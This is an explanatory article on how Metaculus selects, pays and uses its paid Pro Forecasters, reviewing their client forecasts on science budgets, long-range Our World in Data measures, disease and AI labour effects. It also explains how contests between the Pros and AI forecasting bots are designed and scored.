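# The Metaculus Pro Forecasters: how they are chosen, used and scored

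## Who are the Pro Forecasters, and how are they chosen and paid?

Metaculus is a website where people forecast public events as probabilities and are scored once the outcomes are known. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin created it. Most of its forecasters take part out of interest, for a place in a public ranking or for a share of prize money. A small group, the Pro Forecasters (or Pros), are paid for their work. Metaculus picks them mainly from its best scorers, gives them questions to forecast for clients, and expects a written explanation, called a rationale, with their forecasts. It also has them compete against AI forecasting programs in its contests.

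Whoever writes a forecasting question sets out in advance what would count as a Yes, a No or a particular value, so that people can agree on the answer afterwards. One example in the Metaculus FAQ asked whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021. The rate fell below 5% before then, so the question resolved as No. Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, which means officially recording its outcome, and the forecasters' scores are based on that outcome. If the evidence stays unclear, or a key assumption of the question turns out to be false, the administrators void the question and nobody gets a score. Some questions ask for a quantity, a date or one option from a list instead of a Yes or No, and forecasters spread their probability over the possible answers.

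Metaculus combines all these individual forecasts into a public aggregate, the Community Prediction. This is the median of each person's latest forecast, with more recent forecasts given more weight. In a worked example with three people at 80%, 60% and 20%, the result is 60%, so a single outlier has limited effect. Metaculus writes that this aggregate is often "better than any individual predictor", which raises the question of why it pays individual forecasters.

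Metaculus uses Pros partly because volunteers choose their own questions. For *Forecasting Our World in Data*, a 2022 project on global statistics up to a century ahead, Metaculus opened a public tournament to a community of more than 2,000 forecasters, and the average question drew 19 of them. It also engaged nearly 20 Pros, at least ten of whom worked on every question in the Pro set. Clients also want to know the reasoning behind a forecast, which volunteers have no duty to explain. Pros forecast on private question sets as well as public ones. In an advertisement for a head of consulting services, Metaculus cited growing demand from governments, NGOs, think tanks and corporations, and hoped the work would become "a sustainable revenue stream". The advertisement concerns consulting in general, but Pro forecasting is one of the services Metaculus can sell.

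### The people

The programme began in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *Metaculus Year in Review 2022*, Gaia Dempsey, then the chief executive, presented it as a response to the uncertainty the war had caused. She wrote that the company had recruited over 30 candidates and designed new procedures, including a review for information hazards (a check on whether publishing a forecast or its reasoning could help somebody do harm). It is unclear how many of those candidates went on to do paid work. The Federation of American Scientists' *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*, a 2023 interview, gives the group's size as about two dozen.

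Metaculus introduces three of its Pros on the page where it offers Pros for hire. Peter Wildeford worked as a data scientist before co-founding the research group Rethink Priorities and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank on advanced AI. Metaculus gives only first names for the other two. Isabel was a research fellow on global catastrophic risks at the funder Coefficient Giving and a senior research assistant at the Federal Reserve Board. Scott is a geopolitical analyst who advises on the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. All three have forecast on AI for Metaculus.

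A company naturally puts its most impressive people on such a page. Schoenegger, who joined the team in its first year, described a more mixed group. Some were over 50 with long professional experience, some had just finished their doctorates, and some had a main job unrelated to forecasting. At least one Pro has also been on the staff. Metaculus' *Introducing 'Shared Vision'*, which announces a series of essays by Pros, lists Ryan Beck as both a Pro and the company's Forecasting Program Coordinator.

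### The entry standard

In its report on the Our World in Data project Metaculus printed five conditions. A Pro had to:

- have scored in the top 2% of all Metaculus forecasters
- have forecast on at least 75 questions that had since resolved
- have a year or more of forecasting experience
- have forecast across several subject areas
- have a history of writing commentary to explain the forecasts

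The last condition excludes people who forecast very accurately but don't explain their forecasts in writing. They would not be useful to a client who is paying for explanations.

The November 2026 FAQ keeps the 75 questions, the year and the range of subjects, but has no percentage. Metaculus now ranks candidates on a weighted average of three of its leaderboards, taken over several periods. Peer Accuracy, which has the heaviest weight, measures how a forecaster did against others on the same questions. Baseline Accuracy measures performance against an impartial baseline. Metaculus explained when it introduced the new leaderboards in November 2023 that this score is a sum over questions, so a steady output of good forecasts raises it. The third leaderboard is for comments. A candidate needs good scores on all three. Metaculus does not give the exact weights, so an outsider cannot reproduce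 the list. Some of the choice is also clearly a matter of judgement, since the company looks for people who will disagree with their peers and stay polite about it.

This method favours people who are accurate, forecast a lot and write well. That seems sensible for client work, but less clearly right for comparing AI with the most accurate humans available.

Metaculus says it may also consider people who have shown excellent forecasting ability elsewhere. Judging by figures the company released in the summer of 2026, any forecasters chosen this way have since built up a record on Metaculus too.

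### What the 2026 figures mean

In a note of 8 July 2026, Metaculus wrote that every Pro had at least 176 resolved questions and that the median Pro had over 900. It estimated that every current Pro had ranked in the top 0.1% of forecasters on the platform, with the median Pro closer to the top 0.02%.

The 0.1% figure must be based on a much larger count of users than the earlier 2% figure, so the change can't be read as a twentyfold rise in the standard. The top 2% of about 2,000 forecasters is 40 people, which is enough to include two dozen Pros, but the top 0.1% would be only two people. How much larger the count must be depends on the number of Pros, which the note does not include. If there are still 24, and they all held their ranks on one list at one time, fitting them into the top 0.1% takes at least 24,000 users (24 ÷ 0.001). Fitting half of them into the top 0.02% takes at least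 60,000 (12 ÷ 0.0002).

Such counts are plausible if the denominator includes everyone who ever made a few forecasts. Metaculus (2025) reported over 17,000 registrations for a single contest, run with the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, and over 3,000 forecasters in another. Many people who sign up for one contest presumably make a handful of forecasts and leave. Each of them slightly raises the percentile rank of every regular forecaster, even if the regulars' forecasts haven't improved.

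The words "has ranked" are also ambiguous, because Metaculus did not specify which ranking it used. User profiles show a "best ever" rank, the highest position the person has ever reached, for each medal category. If the July figures use these ranks, the Pros may have reached the top 0.1% at different times or on different lists, and the minimum user counts above no longer follow.

The question counts are better evidence, because a resolved question is the same unit in both years. But 176 is the lowest total among current Pros and may include questions they answered after joining, so it does not show that the company has raised its minimum for entry. The FAQ still lists that minimum as 75.

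### The argument with Good Judgment

Metaculus released those figures during a dispute about AI forecasting. On 2 July the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI systems had caught up with the best human forecasters or were about to. Warren Hatch replied in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* on behalf of Good Judgment Inc, the separate company that certifies Superforecasters and owns that word as a trademark. Hatch's main complaint was that nobody had given current AI systems and Superforecasters the same questions at the same time. Hatch also said that Metaculus had good forecasters, including its Pros, but that they were not Superforecasters. Hatch described superforecasting as a specific, research-based process in which a diverse team of trained forecasters pool their views. Good Judgment only considers certifying people who have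 forecast at least 100 questions on its public site.

Metaculus replied that the piece had mischaracterised its selection as "whoever ran hottest last quarter" (Metaculus's quotation marks). It said that Pros are chosen on multi-year records, and that it also runs them in teams and aggregates their views. It added, correctly, that it already runs contests between bots and Pros on shared questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports that the most recent one ended almost level. But Hatch's point was about Superforecasters, so a contest with Pros cannot answer it.

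The published selection rules support Metaculus against the phrase it quoted. They require a year's experience and 75 resolved questions, and they average performance over several leaderboard periods, so one strong quarter would not be enough to qualify. "Multi-year" overstates the written minimum, which is one year. Metaculus's comparison of question counts is less fair. It set the 176 questions of its least experienced Pro beside Good Judgment's threshold of 100, but that threshold is a minimum for applicants, while the 176 belongs to someone already selected. The comparable minimums are 75 for Metaculus and 100 for Good Judgment, and neither reflects how hard the questions were.

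Hatch is right that the two titles stand for different procedures, but some people hold both, including Jared Leibowitch and Robert de Neufville, two of the essayists Metaculus introduced in its series. In October 2022, Metaculus (2022) announced that the two companies would compare the groups by having a cohort of Pros and a cohort of Superforecasters forecast the same ten questions on their separate platforms. The questions had horizons of one to a hundred years, so much of the comparison can't be made yet.

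### Does a good record last?

Choosing forecasters by their record assumes that people who have scored well will keep scoring well. Schoenegger, who had made about 6,000 forecasts on the site in roughly 18 months when he spoke to the Federation of American Scientists, was not sure of this. He said nobody could tell yet whether his own record meant he would keep beating the typical forecaster for the next four decades.

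A forecaster's score reflects both skill and luck, and whoever tops a list of thousands has probably been luckier than most, so their later scores may fall back towards the average (regression to the mean). A longer record reduces the effect of luck. If results on different questions were independent, the noise in an average score would shrink with the square root of the number of questions, and a record of 900 questions would have about 29% as much noise as a record of 75. The true gain is smaller because real questions are not independent (ten questions about one war can all go wrong together). Still, forecasting skill seems to persist. In the research tournament from which Good Judgment grew, roughly 70% of the superforecasters kept that standing from one year to the next, with some slippage towards the average.

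Metaculus's own data gives less support to the idea that a few proven forecasters beat a whole crowd. For each binary question in a sample from the site, a Metaculus employee ranked users by their record before the question opened, then recalculated the Community Prediction using only the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 users, and again without them. The employee compared the results using the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The sample included 1,033 questions with at least 50 forecasters, 175 with at least 200, and only 27 with at least 600.

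The top-ranked groups almost always did worse than the full crowd. A group of five did worse even than the rest of the crowd. Groups of 20 or more reliably beat the rest of the crowd, but only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. Past records still carried some information. The crowd did worse without its best forecasters, and most comparisons were won by the Metaculus Prediction, a now retired aggregate that gave more weight to users with better records and pushed the result towards 0 or 1.

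The employee noted that none of this tested the Pros. Metaculus selects Pros on several criteria, and paid forecasters with a named responsibility may work harder than volunteers. Stale forecasts may also explain much of the result. A few strong volunteers can forecast once and move on, while a large crowd nearly always includes someone who has just read the news. When a reader suggested that this might explain the whole effect, the employee guessed that it explained at least a sizeable part. The forecasts of Pros, who are paid and have a duty to update, should go stale less often.

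The analysis included only questions with at least 50 forecasters, and the small groups did best relative to the crowd on the questions with the fewest forecasters. It therefore gives clients little reason to buy Pro forecasts for accuracy alone on a question that several hundred people are already answering. It is much less relevant to questions that few people answer, such as the public ones in the Our World in Data project, which drew 19 forecasters on average.

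### Pay and the incentive to explain

In a public tournament, players share a fixed pool of money according to how much they forecast and how accurate they were. The Our World in Data tournament had $8,000 for the one-year questions and $8,000 for the three-year ones. Sharing a fixed pool gives players a reason to keep useful insights to themselves. In a simplified example, two players split $1,000 in proportion to their points. If one has 60 points and the other 40, the leader gets $600. If the leader then explains a useful insight and the rival catches up to 60, the combined forecast improves, but the leader gets only $500.

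Organisers can correct for this by paying for comments too. The same tournament offered $4,000 for commentary on its 10-, 30- and 100-year questions, where accuracy prizes would have taken many years to award. The arrangement with the Pros goes further by making rationales part of the job. Schoenegger said that public tournaments always involve a tension between helping the community and winning, whereas on the Pro team "writing out rationale is part of what we are incentivized to do". He enjoyed reading how colleagues with quite different methods had reached their forecasts.

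Sharing reasoning openly can also weaken an aggregate forecast, which works because its members make different mistakes. People who read one another's reasoning early may start to make the same ones. Schoenegger guarded against this in one tournament by entering all his forecasts on the first day, before other people's could sway him.

Metaculus's pay rate for Pros does not appear in its FAQ, on the page where clients hire Pros, in the notice for the head of consulting or in Schoenegger's interview. Metaculus has published other fees, and in a call for essayists it offered $300 an essay and $25 for each forecast question. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has a separate scheme of the same name, which pays $200 a month for 8 to 10 hours' work, or $20 to $25 an hour, according to its *RFI Pro Forecaster Program* page for 2025. The Metaculus documents also do not state whether any part of a Pro's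 fee depends on accuracy, or how many hours a forecast is supposed to take. The time spent matters for the contests with AI, because a forecast that took a Pro ten minutes and one that took an afternoon are different standards to beat.

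## What have they been hired to forecast?

A client usually starts with a worry that is too vague to score. Metaculus staff help turn it into questions with definite answers, or find questions already on the site that cover it. They then pick a team of Pros and agree on a timetable. The Pros can work on the public site. Metaculus tells prospective partners that they can also work on a private copy of the platform inside the client's organisation. The client receives probabilities, the reasoning behind them and, on longer jobs, updates.

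In 2025, for example, the Abundance & Growth Fund, part of the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), commissioned forecasts of what would happen to US science funding under the Trump administration. For Metaculus' *Research Agencies Outlook* (2025), the staff broke this down into twelve numbers, covering how much Congress would appropriate to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in each of three fiscal years, and how much of the money each agency would commit. Fifteen Pros answered, and Metaculus gave each Pro's latest forecast equal weight. It published the report on 16 September, eight days after the cut-off for forecasts. Some of the outcomes are already known.

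President Trump had asked for $3.9bn for the NSF in 2026, down from $9.06bn. The House proposed $7bn and the Senate $9bn. The Pros noted that Congress had rejected every NSF cut Trump requested in his first term, and judged that the Senate had the most influence. Their median forecast was $8.32bn, and they gave a 50% chance that the figure would fall between $7.78bn and $8.78bn. Congress settled on about $8.75bn, according to Physics Today's *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*.

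The Pros were right that the deep cut would fail, and the result fell inside their range, close to the top. But their median missed by $0.43bn, which was worse than two crude guesses. The previous year's budget would have missed by $0.31bn and the Senate's proposal by $0.25bn. A funder planning for bad outcomes also needs a range, which the crude guesses don't provide. One result can't show whether the Pros' range was too wide or too narrow.

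The NIH forecast is harder to judge. The Pros' median was $48.22bn, with a 50% range from $47.26bn to $48.98bn. Agarwal, in *Congress Wraps Up FY26 Science and Education Funding Bills, Avoiding Deep Cuts*, puts the final figure at $47.2bn, just below that range. But Harvard's *Congress Moves to Finalize FY26 Appropriations* (2026) lists another $1.5bn separately for ARPA-H, a health research agency. If the question counts that money, the total is about $48.7bn, which is within the Pros' range.

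### A hundred years of Our World in Data

The largest published Pro project is Forecasting Our World in Data, named after the website that supplied its statistics. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, paid for it. Metaculus released questions on 30 measures in three batches of ten in October 2022. The public could forecast all 30, and the Pros covered 20. Metaculus chose the ten it ranked highest, and Good Judgment, which had a grant from the same fund, chose the other ten.

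Each question asked for values in 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122, so the Pros' set came to 100 forecasts. Metaculus hoped its forecasters would seriously consider upheavals that official projections tend to leave out, such as runaway AI progress or a global catastrophe.

For the near years, the Pros mostly extrapolated from past trends. One Pro, forecasting the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer, started from the 2022 record of 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The Pro used the average growth since 2011 (1.53 times a year) for the median and the average since 1993 (1.74 times a year) for the 75th percentile. Three years of growth at 1.53 gives about 3.9 × 10¹⁸ for 2025, close to the group's median of 4.1 × 10¹⁸. Growth then slowed to about 1.18 times a year, and the fastest machine on the TOP500 list in November 2025 ran at 1.8 × 10¹⁸.

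Metaculus found that the Pros' most common habit was to cite a colleague's rationale and then adjust their own forecast, and that the group sometimes converged as a result. This spreads good information quickly but makes their forecasts somewhat less independent.

The table compares the two groups on six measures where their 2025 forecasts differed and there is a reasonable figure for the outcome. The Pro forecasts are medians, while the public forecasts are from the Metaculus Prediction, the retired weighted aggregate.

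| Measure, 2025 | Pros | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects launched into space | 4,300 | 4,000 | 4,510 |
| CO₂ emissions (billion tonnes) | 38.1 | 36.2 | 38.1 (projected) |
| Nuclear warheads in stockpiles | 9,520 | 9,380 | about 9,610 |
| People living in liberal democracies | 1.0bn | 1.1bn | about 0.6bn |
| Fastest supercomputer (operations per second) | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
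| Largest AI training run (operations) | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

The outcomes come from Our World in Data, the Global Carbon Project, the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, the V-Dem Institute's democracy ratings, the TOP500 list and the research group Epoch AI. Some are not the official resolutions, and comparing six medians is much cruder than proper scoring, but the Pros were closer than the public on five of the six. The gap matters on CO₂ because the public expected emissions to dip and the Pros did not. On democracy and supercomputers, both groups were badly wrong in the same direction, the Pros only slightly less so.

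The exception is the computation used to train the largest AI model, a rough measure of how fast AI developers are scaling up. The Pros' median forecast was 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations for 2023 and 2.9 × 10²⁵ for 2025, which implies that it would slightly more than double each year. They knew that GPT-4 was coming and expected a large increase, but the actual increase was much larger. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. The page for an older Metaculus question, *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), also lists the training question with the Grok 4 figure beside it, but doesn't label the figure as an outcome or a current forecast.

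On those estimates, the Pros' forecasts were too low by a factor of nearly 8 for 2023 and about 17 for 2025. Most of the error was already present in 2023. Between then and 2025 the record grew about tenfold, while the Pros' forecasts implied growth by a factor of 4.5. The public median was also too low, by a factor of about 4 for 2023 and 8 for 2025. The official scores could look different, because questions in this project generally resolve on the first credible figure that Our World in Data publishes, even if later estimates differ. A Pro who put substantial probability on very high values would also have scored better than the median suggests.

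The public's forecast of AI investment also seems to have been more accurate than the Pros', though this depends on what counts as investment. For 2025 the Pros forecast $340bn in 2021 dollars and the public $489bn. Stanford's AI Index counted about $582bn of corporate investment that year, or roughly $490bn in 2021 dollars, so the public was almost exactly right and the Pros were about 30% too low. If only private funding rounds count, the total is nearer $290bn and the Pros were closer. The broader measure seems to fit the question better, because Good Judgment Open (2023), the company's public site, used the broad total for 2021, $176bn, as the starting point for a very similar question.

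Neither Metaculus nor Good Judgment seems to have published the comparison between Pros and Superforecasters that they announced in October 2022. Metaculus described it then as voluntary and separate from the grant, so perhaps nobody had to finish it. The final project report, from February 2023, has no Superforecaster numbers. The companies could publish a partial comparison now, because many of the 2023 and 2025 values are known. It would be the most direct evidence yet on whether the two groups forecast equally well.

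In one of the longest forecasts, most Pros expected a world population of 8 or 9 billion in 2122, but the group also gave a 16% chance that it would be below 500 million. Population was one of only two questions on which human extinction would count as an answer. Metaculus would void the others if humanity died out or no longer had a developed society, so those forecasts apply only to futures in which a developed society survives.

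### Disease forecasts for the CDC

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) needed a forecast that changed with the news. Metaculus worked with CDC staff to design a process for the respiratory disease season. The Pros forecast in a public contest, the Respiratory Outlook Tournament, and updated their numbers and reasoning through the season. Metaculus also sent the CDC a monthly report.

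When avian influenza and measles emerged as threats during the season, the Pros revised their forecasts to reflect the latest information. A team already in place can do this in days, without waiting for somebody to build and test a new disease model. But Metaculus gives no example of a forecast before and after such a revision, so it's hard to tell whether the Pros anticipated developments or only reacted to them.

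Metaculus has published this work as a case study for people thinking of hiring Pros. The case study includes no accuracy score, no comparison with the CDC's own expectations and no decision that the agency made differently because of a forecast. The monthly reports show that the CDC received the forecasts regularly, but the case study offers no evidence on whether they helped.

### The Labor Automation Forecasting Hub

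In April 2026 Metaculus launched the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a public page of forecasts on how AI will change work in the United States. It covers total employment, individual occupations, wages, working hours, graduate unemployment and college degrees, mostly for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Metaculus thanks more than 30 outside advisers, several of them from foundations, but names no funder.

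Anyone can forecast on the questions, but five Pros must also explain their forecasts. In a version of the page that cites data from May 2026, the combined median forecast put US employment 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. Metaculus recalculates these figures whenever somebody enters a new forecast. The official projection, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, is growth of about 3% over the next decade. The gap between that and the 2035 forecast is about seven percentage points, or roughly 11 million jobs in a workforce of about 160 million.

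Metaculus treats the official projection as a picture of the economy with little or no AI, and attributes most of the gap between it and the forecast to AI. That is a reasonable guess, but the two figures could also differ because the forecasters disagree with the Bureau about recessions or retirement. Metaculus has therefore asked two conditional questions, one about employment if the economy keeps growing and the other about employment if AI stops improving on benchmarks. If the forecasters still expected a 4% fall with AI stuck at its 2026 level, AI progress could hardly be the cause. Metaculus plans to publish the comparison in an update, probably using only the Pros' forecasts, so that the same people answer every version of the question.

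The Pros' rationales are the main evidence so far. One Pro argued that if AI stalled, its effects would be "wide and shallow", and the labour market could absorb most of them. Another expected AI to destroy jobs faster than people could find new uses for labour. The rationales are useful because a reader can disagree with a particular step. They also show why the forecasters disagree with existing research on which jobs AI can do. That research ranks teachers as highly exposed, but the forecasters expect only a mild decline in teaching jobs, because schools and parents will want a person in the classroom. Warehouse workers rank as barely exposed, but the forecasters think robots will start to replace more of them by 2035.

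The hub's headline figure is the Community Prediction, which includes everybody's forecasts, and Metaculus doesn't show the five Pros' forecasts separately. A rationale printed next to a chart may therefore come from someone who disagrees with the forecast shown. For example, one forecaster expects mass unemployment by 2035, compared with today's rate of about 4%, which sounds much worse than the predicted 4% fall in employment. In the two earlier reports, on research budgets and on Our World in Data, Metaculus did publish the Pros' figures separately, so readers can tell whose forecasts they are scoring.

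### Work with less of a public record

Apart from contests against bots, the labour hub and the AI questions in the Our World in Data set are the clearest public examples of Pros forecasting on AI. The short biographies on Metaculus's page for hiring Pros suggest that they have done other AI work. The biographies list projects on AI, nuclear risks, synthetic biology and supply chains, but don't name the clients or give any results.

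Pros have also helped to judge ideas for research. Metaculus announced a tournament in which they would work with 25 subject experts on proposals for focused research organisations, non-profits set up to solve a single technical problem. The forecasts were meant to help decide how to allocate $50 million. Such forecasts are hard to score even when they are public, because nobody learns how a rejected proposal would have turned out.

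Only the client can score the Pros' answers to private questions once the outcomes are known. Outsiders see only the projects that Metaculus and its clients choose to publish, and satisfied clients are presumably more willing to agree to publication. Even a client with full access may have too few results to learn much. The research budget report contains twelve forecasts, but they concern two agencies and one political fight, so a single surprise in Congress could make most of them wrong.

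Clients can check the reasoning and arithmetic straight away, and it is worth doing. In the Our World in Data report, Metaculus wrote that some forecasters had calculated economic growth per person as high as 40% a year through 2122, and that this would multiply output per person by 78,000. A century of 40% growth would multiply it by about 400 trillion, while a factor of 78,000 needs only about 12% a year. One of the two numbers must be wrong, and a reader can't tell which the forecasters meant.

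People alive now will probably see only checks of this kind on the forecasts for distant years. The labour forecasts for 2035 can be compared with outcomes in about a decade, but the last part of Metaculus' *What will be total annual investment (in 2021 USD) in AI companies* (2022) is due to resolve on 2 May 2123. Forecasters on that question expected that Metaculus would have to void the parts for 2052 and 2122, because by then it might make no sense to talk about investment in AI companies.

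## How is their accuracy measured against AI?

Each contest between Pros and bots gives outsiders about a hundred outcomes to score within a few months, while client projects give them few. The bots are programs that forecast each question without human help. Before the outcomes are known, ten paid Pros forecast a set of questions that Metaculus also gives to the bots. Neither side can see the other's forecasts, and only the forecast in place at a fixed time counts.

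The bots and the humans have never had the same amount of time to forecast. In the first contest, in the summer of 2024, Metaculus gave the bots 24 hours per question and the humans typically one to three days. By the second quarter of 2025, it gave the bots two hours and the Pros two days. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the bots had an hour and a half and the Pros three days.

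This probably handicaps the bots less than it seems to, because a program can search the news and produce a forecast in minutes. In spring 2026 the bots also forecast during the last hour and a half of the Pros' three days, so they could use any news that had broken by then. A Pro who answered on the first day had to come back and update the forecast to use that news. Metaculus does not report how long the Pros worked on each question.

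The 2024 contests had only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in early 2025, and the 99 shared questions it scored in spring 2026 were 63 yes-or-no, 27 numeric and 9 multiple-choice. All of them had to resolve within months, so the contests test short-range forecasting, and a good result in them is weak evidence of accuracy on forecasts for 2052 or 2122.

In early 2025 the staff picked the Pros' questions by hand from each week's bot questions. They wanted varied subjects and independent outcomes, according to *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*. Since the following quarter they have drawn the questions at random, with some scheduling constraints. A random draw keeps the staff from favouring one side, even by accident, but it can select related questions.

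### Why the questions have to be live

Testing a bot on events that have already happened would be much quicker, but its language model's training data may include the outcome, or its search tool may find an article written afterwards. Filtering search results by date doesn't exclude all such articles, because search engines misdate some pages. Language models are also bad at disregarding information from their training when asked to.

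Even a small leak can matter when the scores are close. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes a test on resolved questions in which the AIA Forecaster system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for a group of superforecasters (lower is better). Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. If leaks had given away the answers to 3% of the questions, that alone would have lowered a score of 0.111 by about 0.003, the whole gap between the two scores. There is no evidence that this happened, but using live questions rules it out.

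Bots could also cheat on live questions by copying good human forecasts, so Metaculus runs the Pro contest in a private space. Bot makers must also keep their own opinions out of their bots' forecasts, and they may not adjust a bot after seeing its answer to an open question. But the 2024 rules let bots use any publicly available forecast, on Metaculus or elsewhere, so a bot could still use human forecasts from another site. Metaculus tried to limit this by favouring questions that nobody else was asking.

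### From a probability to a score

All the scores start from the probability, p, that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the logarithmic score as its natural logarithm:

log score = ln(p)

Someone who forecast an 80% chance of Yes scores ln(0.8), or −0.22, if the answer is Yes, and ln(0.2), or −1.61, if it is No. The best possible score is 0.

Metaculus uses the logarithm because it makes the score proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. A score equal to the probability they gave to the actual outcome would not be proper. A fair die has about a 17% chance of landing on six, but under that rule an honest forecast of 17% would score 0.72 per roll on average, while a forecast of 5% would score 0.80.

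The baseline score compares a forecast with an even spread over the possible answers. For a yes-or-no question the formula is:

baseline score = 100 × (ln(p) − ln(0.5)) ÷ ln(2)

A forecast of 50% scores 0, and 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. For a question with N options, 1/N replaces 0.5 and ln(N) replaces ln(2). A forecaster can get a high baseline score just by answering easy questions, so the score is a poor way to compare people who answered different questions.

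The peer score deals with this by comparing forecasters on the same question:

peer score = 100 × (ln(p) − the average of the other forecasters' log scores)

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 20%, and it happens. Their peer scores are about +84, +41 and −124. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, and these are off by 1 only because of rounding.

On the public site, Metaculus averages scores over the whole time a question is open, which rewards people for forecasting early. The contests with bots instead use spot scores, which count only the forecast standing at a single moment. In 2024 that moment was when Metaculus revealed the Community Prediction, and now it is when the question closes.

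When only two teams compete, the average of the others' log scores is simply the opponent's log score. If b is the probability that the bot team gave to what happened and q is the Pro team's, the peer score becomes the head-to-head score:

head-to-head score = 100 × (ln(b) − ln(q)) = 100 × ln(b ÷ q)

Suppose the Pros give an event a 70% chance and the bots give it 60%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.70), or about −15. If it doesn't, the score uses the probabilities they gave to No, 40% for the bots and 30% for the Pros, so the bots score 100 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.30), or about +29.

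If the Pros are right and such events happen 70% of the time, the bots would average 0.7 × (−15.4) + 0.3 × 28.8, or about −2.2 per question. On questions like this, an error of ten percentage points lowers the average score by only about two points, while luck moves the score on a single question down by 15 or up by 29.

The score also penalizes misplaced confidence heavily. If the bots say 99% and the Pros say 95%, the bots gain 4 points when the event happens and lose 161 when it doesn't, so they need 39 successes to make up for one failure. Metaculus limits these losses by allowing only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. This caps the score on a yes-or-no question at 691 points in either direction, the limit Metaculus now gives. The 2024 version of the FAQ gave 996, the figure for base-2 logarithms.

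On yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, an average of −10 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 90% as much probability as the Pros did (e⁻⁰·¹ ≈ 0.90, as a geometric mean), not that they were ten percentage points off.

### Numeric questions

On a numeric question, forecasters submit a probability curve, and p is the curve's height at the true value. Metaculus rescales each question's range so that a flat curve has a height of about 1. Depending on how much probability a forecaster places near the true value, p can range from 0.01 to about 35.

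The FAQ gives a range of −408 to +408 for peer scores on these questions. The printed peer formula would allow twice that, since 100 × ln(35 ÷ 0.01) is 816, so Metaculus seems to halve the difference on numeric questions, as it says it does for the baseline score. If so, bots with a height of 2 would score about −20, rather than −41, against Pros with a height of 3.

If the true value falls outside the question's range, Metaculus scores only the probability that the forecaster placed beyond that end.

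Bots have had two odd advantages on numeric questions. The first arose when some bot makers noticed that the answer had to be a whole number and had their bots submit a probability curve with a spike at each whole number. This raised the curve at the true value, even though the bots had no better idea what that value would be. Pros, who draw their curves by clicking on a screen, could not easily do the same. When Metaculus discovers this, it converts the question to a format that scores each whole number separately. The second advantage is that the software rejects forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range, so bots aren't penalized for their very worst forecasts. The Pros' screen doesn't allow such forecasts either, but Pros are presumably less likely to attempt them.

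### How ten forecasts become one

Neither team has to agree on a forecast. Metaculus combines the members' forecasts by the same rules for both sides:

- On yes-or-no questions it takes the median, which for ten people is halfway between the fifth and sixth forecasts.
- On multiple-choice questions it takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Medians of 50%, 30% and 10% become about 56%, 33% and 11%.
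- On numeric questions it averages the curves. If half the team expects a petrol price near $3 and half expects one near $4, the combined curve has two humps.

A median limits the effect of any one forecast, so what one member knows can be lost. If a single Pro finds decisive news and raises their forecast to 95% while the other nine stay at 30%, the team's forecast is still 30%.

That Pro can try to persuade the others, though, because Pros see one another's forecasts and can comment on each question. The Pros Metaculus asked in 2025 said that learning to work as a team and borrowing one another's methods had helped them more than AI tools. The bots cannot pool ideas while a question is open, because Metaculus hides their forecasts. The contest therefore compares a practised human team with ten bots that are grouped as a team only in the analysis. It doesn't test whether the Pros would do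 better if they had to discuss each question and agree on an answer.

### Picking the bots

Metaculus chooses the Pros before a contest starts but picks the bot team afterwards, from a much larger field. If it simply took the bots that did best on the shared questions, it would be selecting partly for luck on the same questions that decide the result. The effect could be large. If 100 equally good bots had average scores with independent random errors of 5 points, the luckiest would finish about 12 points above its true level.

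Metaculus chooses which bots to compare with the Pros by ranking them only on questions that the Pros did not answer. In spring 2026, it removed the 100 questions shared with the Pros from the 327 in the bot contest, added up each bot's spot peer scores on the rest and took the top ten. A bot's luck on the remaining questions should not carry over to the shared ones, unless questions in the two sets depend on the same event.

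The method was more complicated in 2024. Metaculus planned to shortlist ten bots and then keep the combination with the most accurate median, again using only the bots' own questions. In the last quarter of that year, this left a "team" of one bot. Early in 2025 Wilson and Bash, who analysed the contest for Metaculus, decided, before they knew the results, to switch to the simpler top ten. The change still makes it harder to compare the 2024 scores with later ones, because the Pros were measured against a single bot in late 2024 and against the median of ten bots after the switch.

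Metaculus also keeps a leaderboard of AI models, which it runs as simple bots with a standard prompt. It scores them with OpenAI's older GPT-4o set at zero, and draws a line for the Pros based on every question that both humans and bots have answered. The leaderboard is useful for tracking models over time, but it leaves out the more elaborate bots that outside developers build, so the Pros' lead there can be larger than their lead over the selected bot team.

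### Questions that depend on one another

Related questions can distort a contest, just as they can a forecaster's record. In 2024, for example, the public site asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox. If the disease spread widely, many of the answers would be Yes.

Metaculus responded by giving such questions less weight. In a group of N logically related questions, each one counted for:

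weight = log₂(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1)

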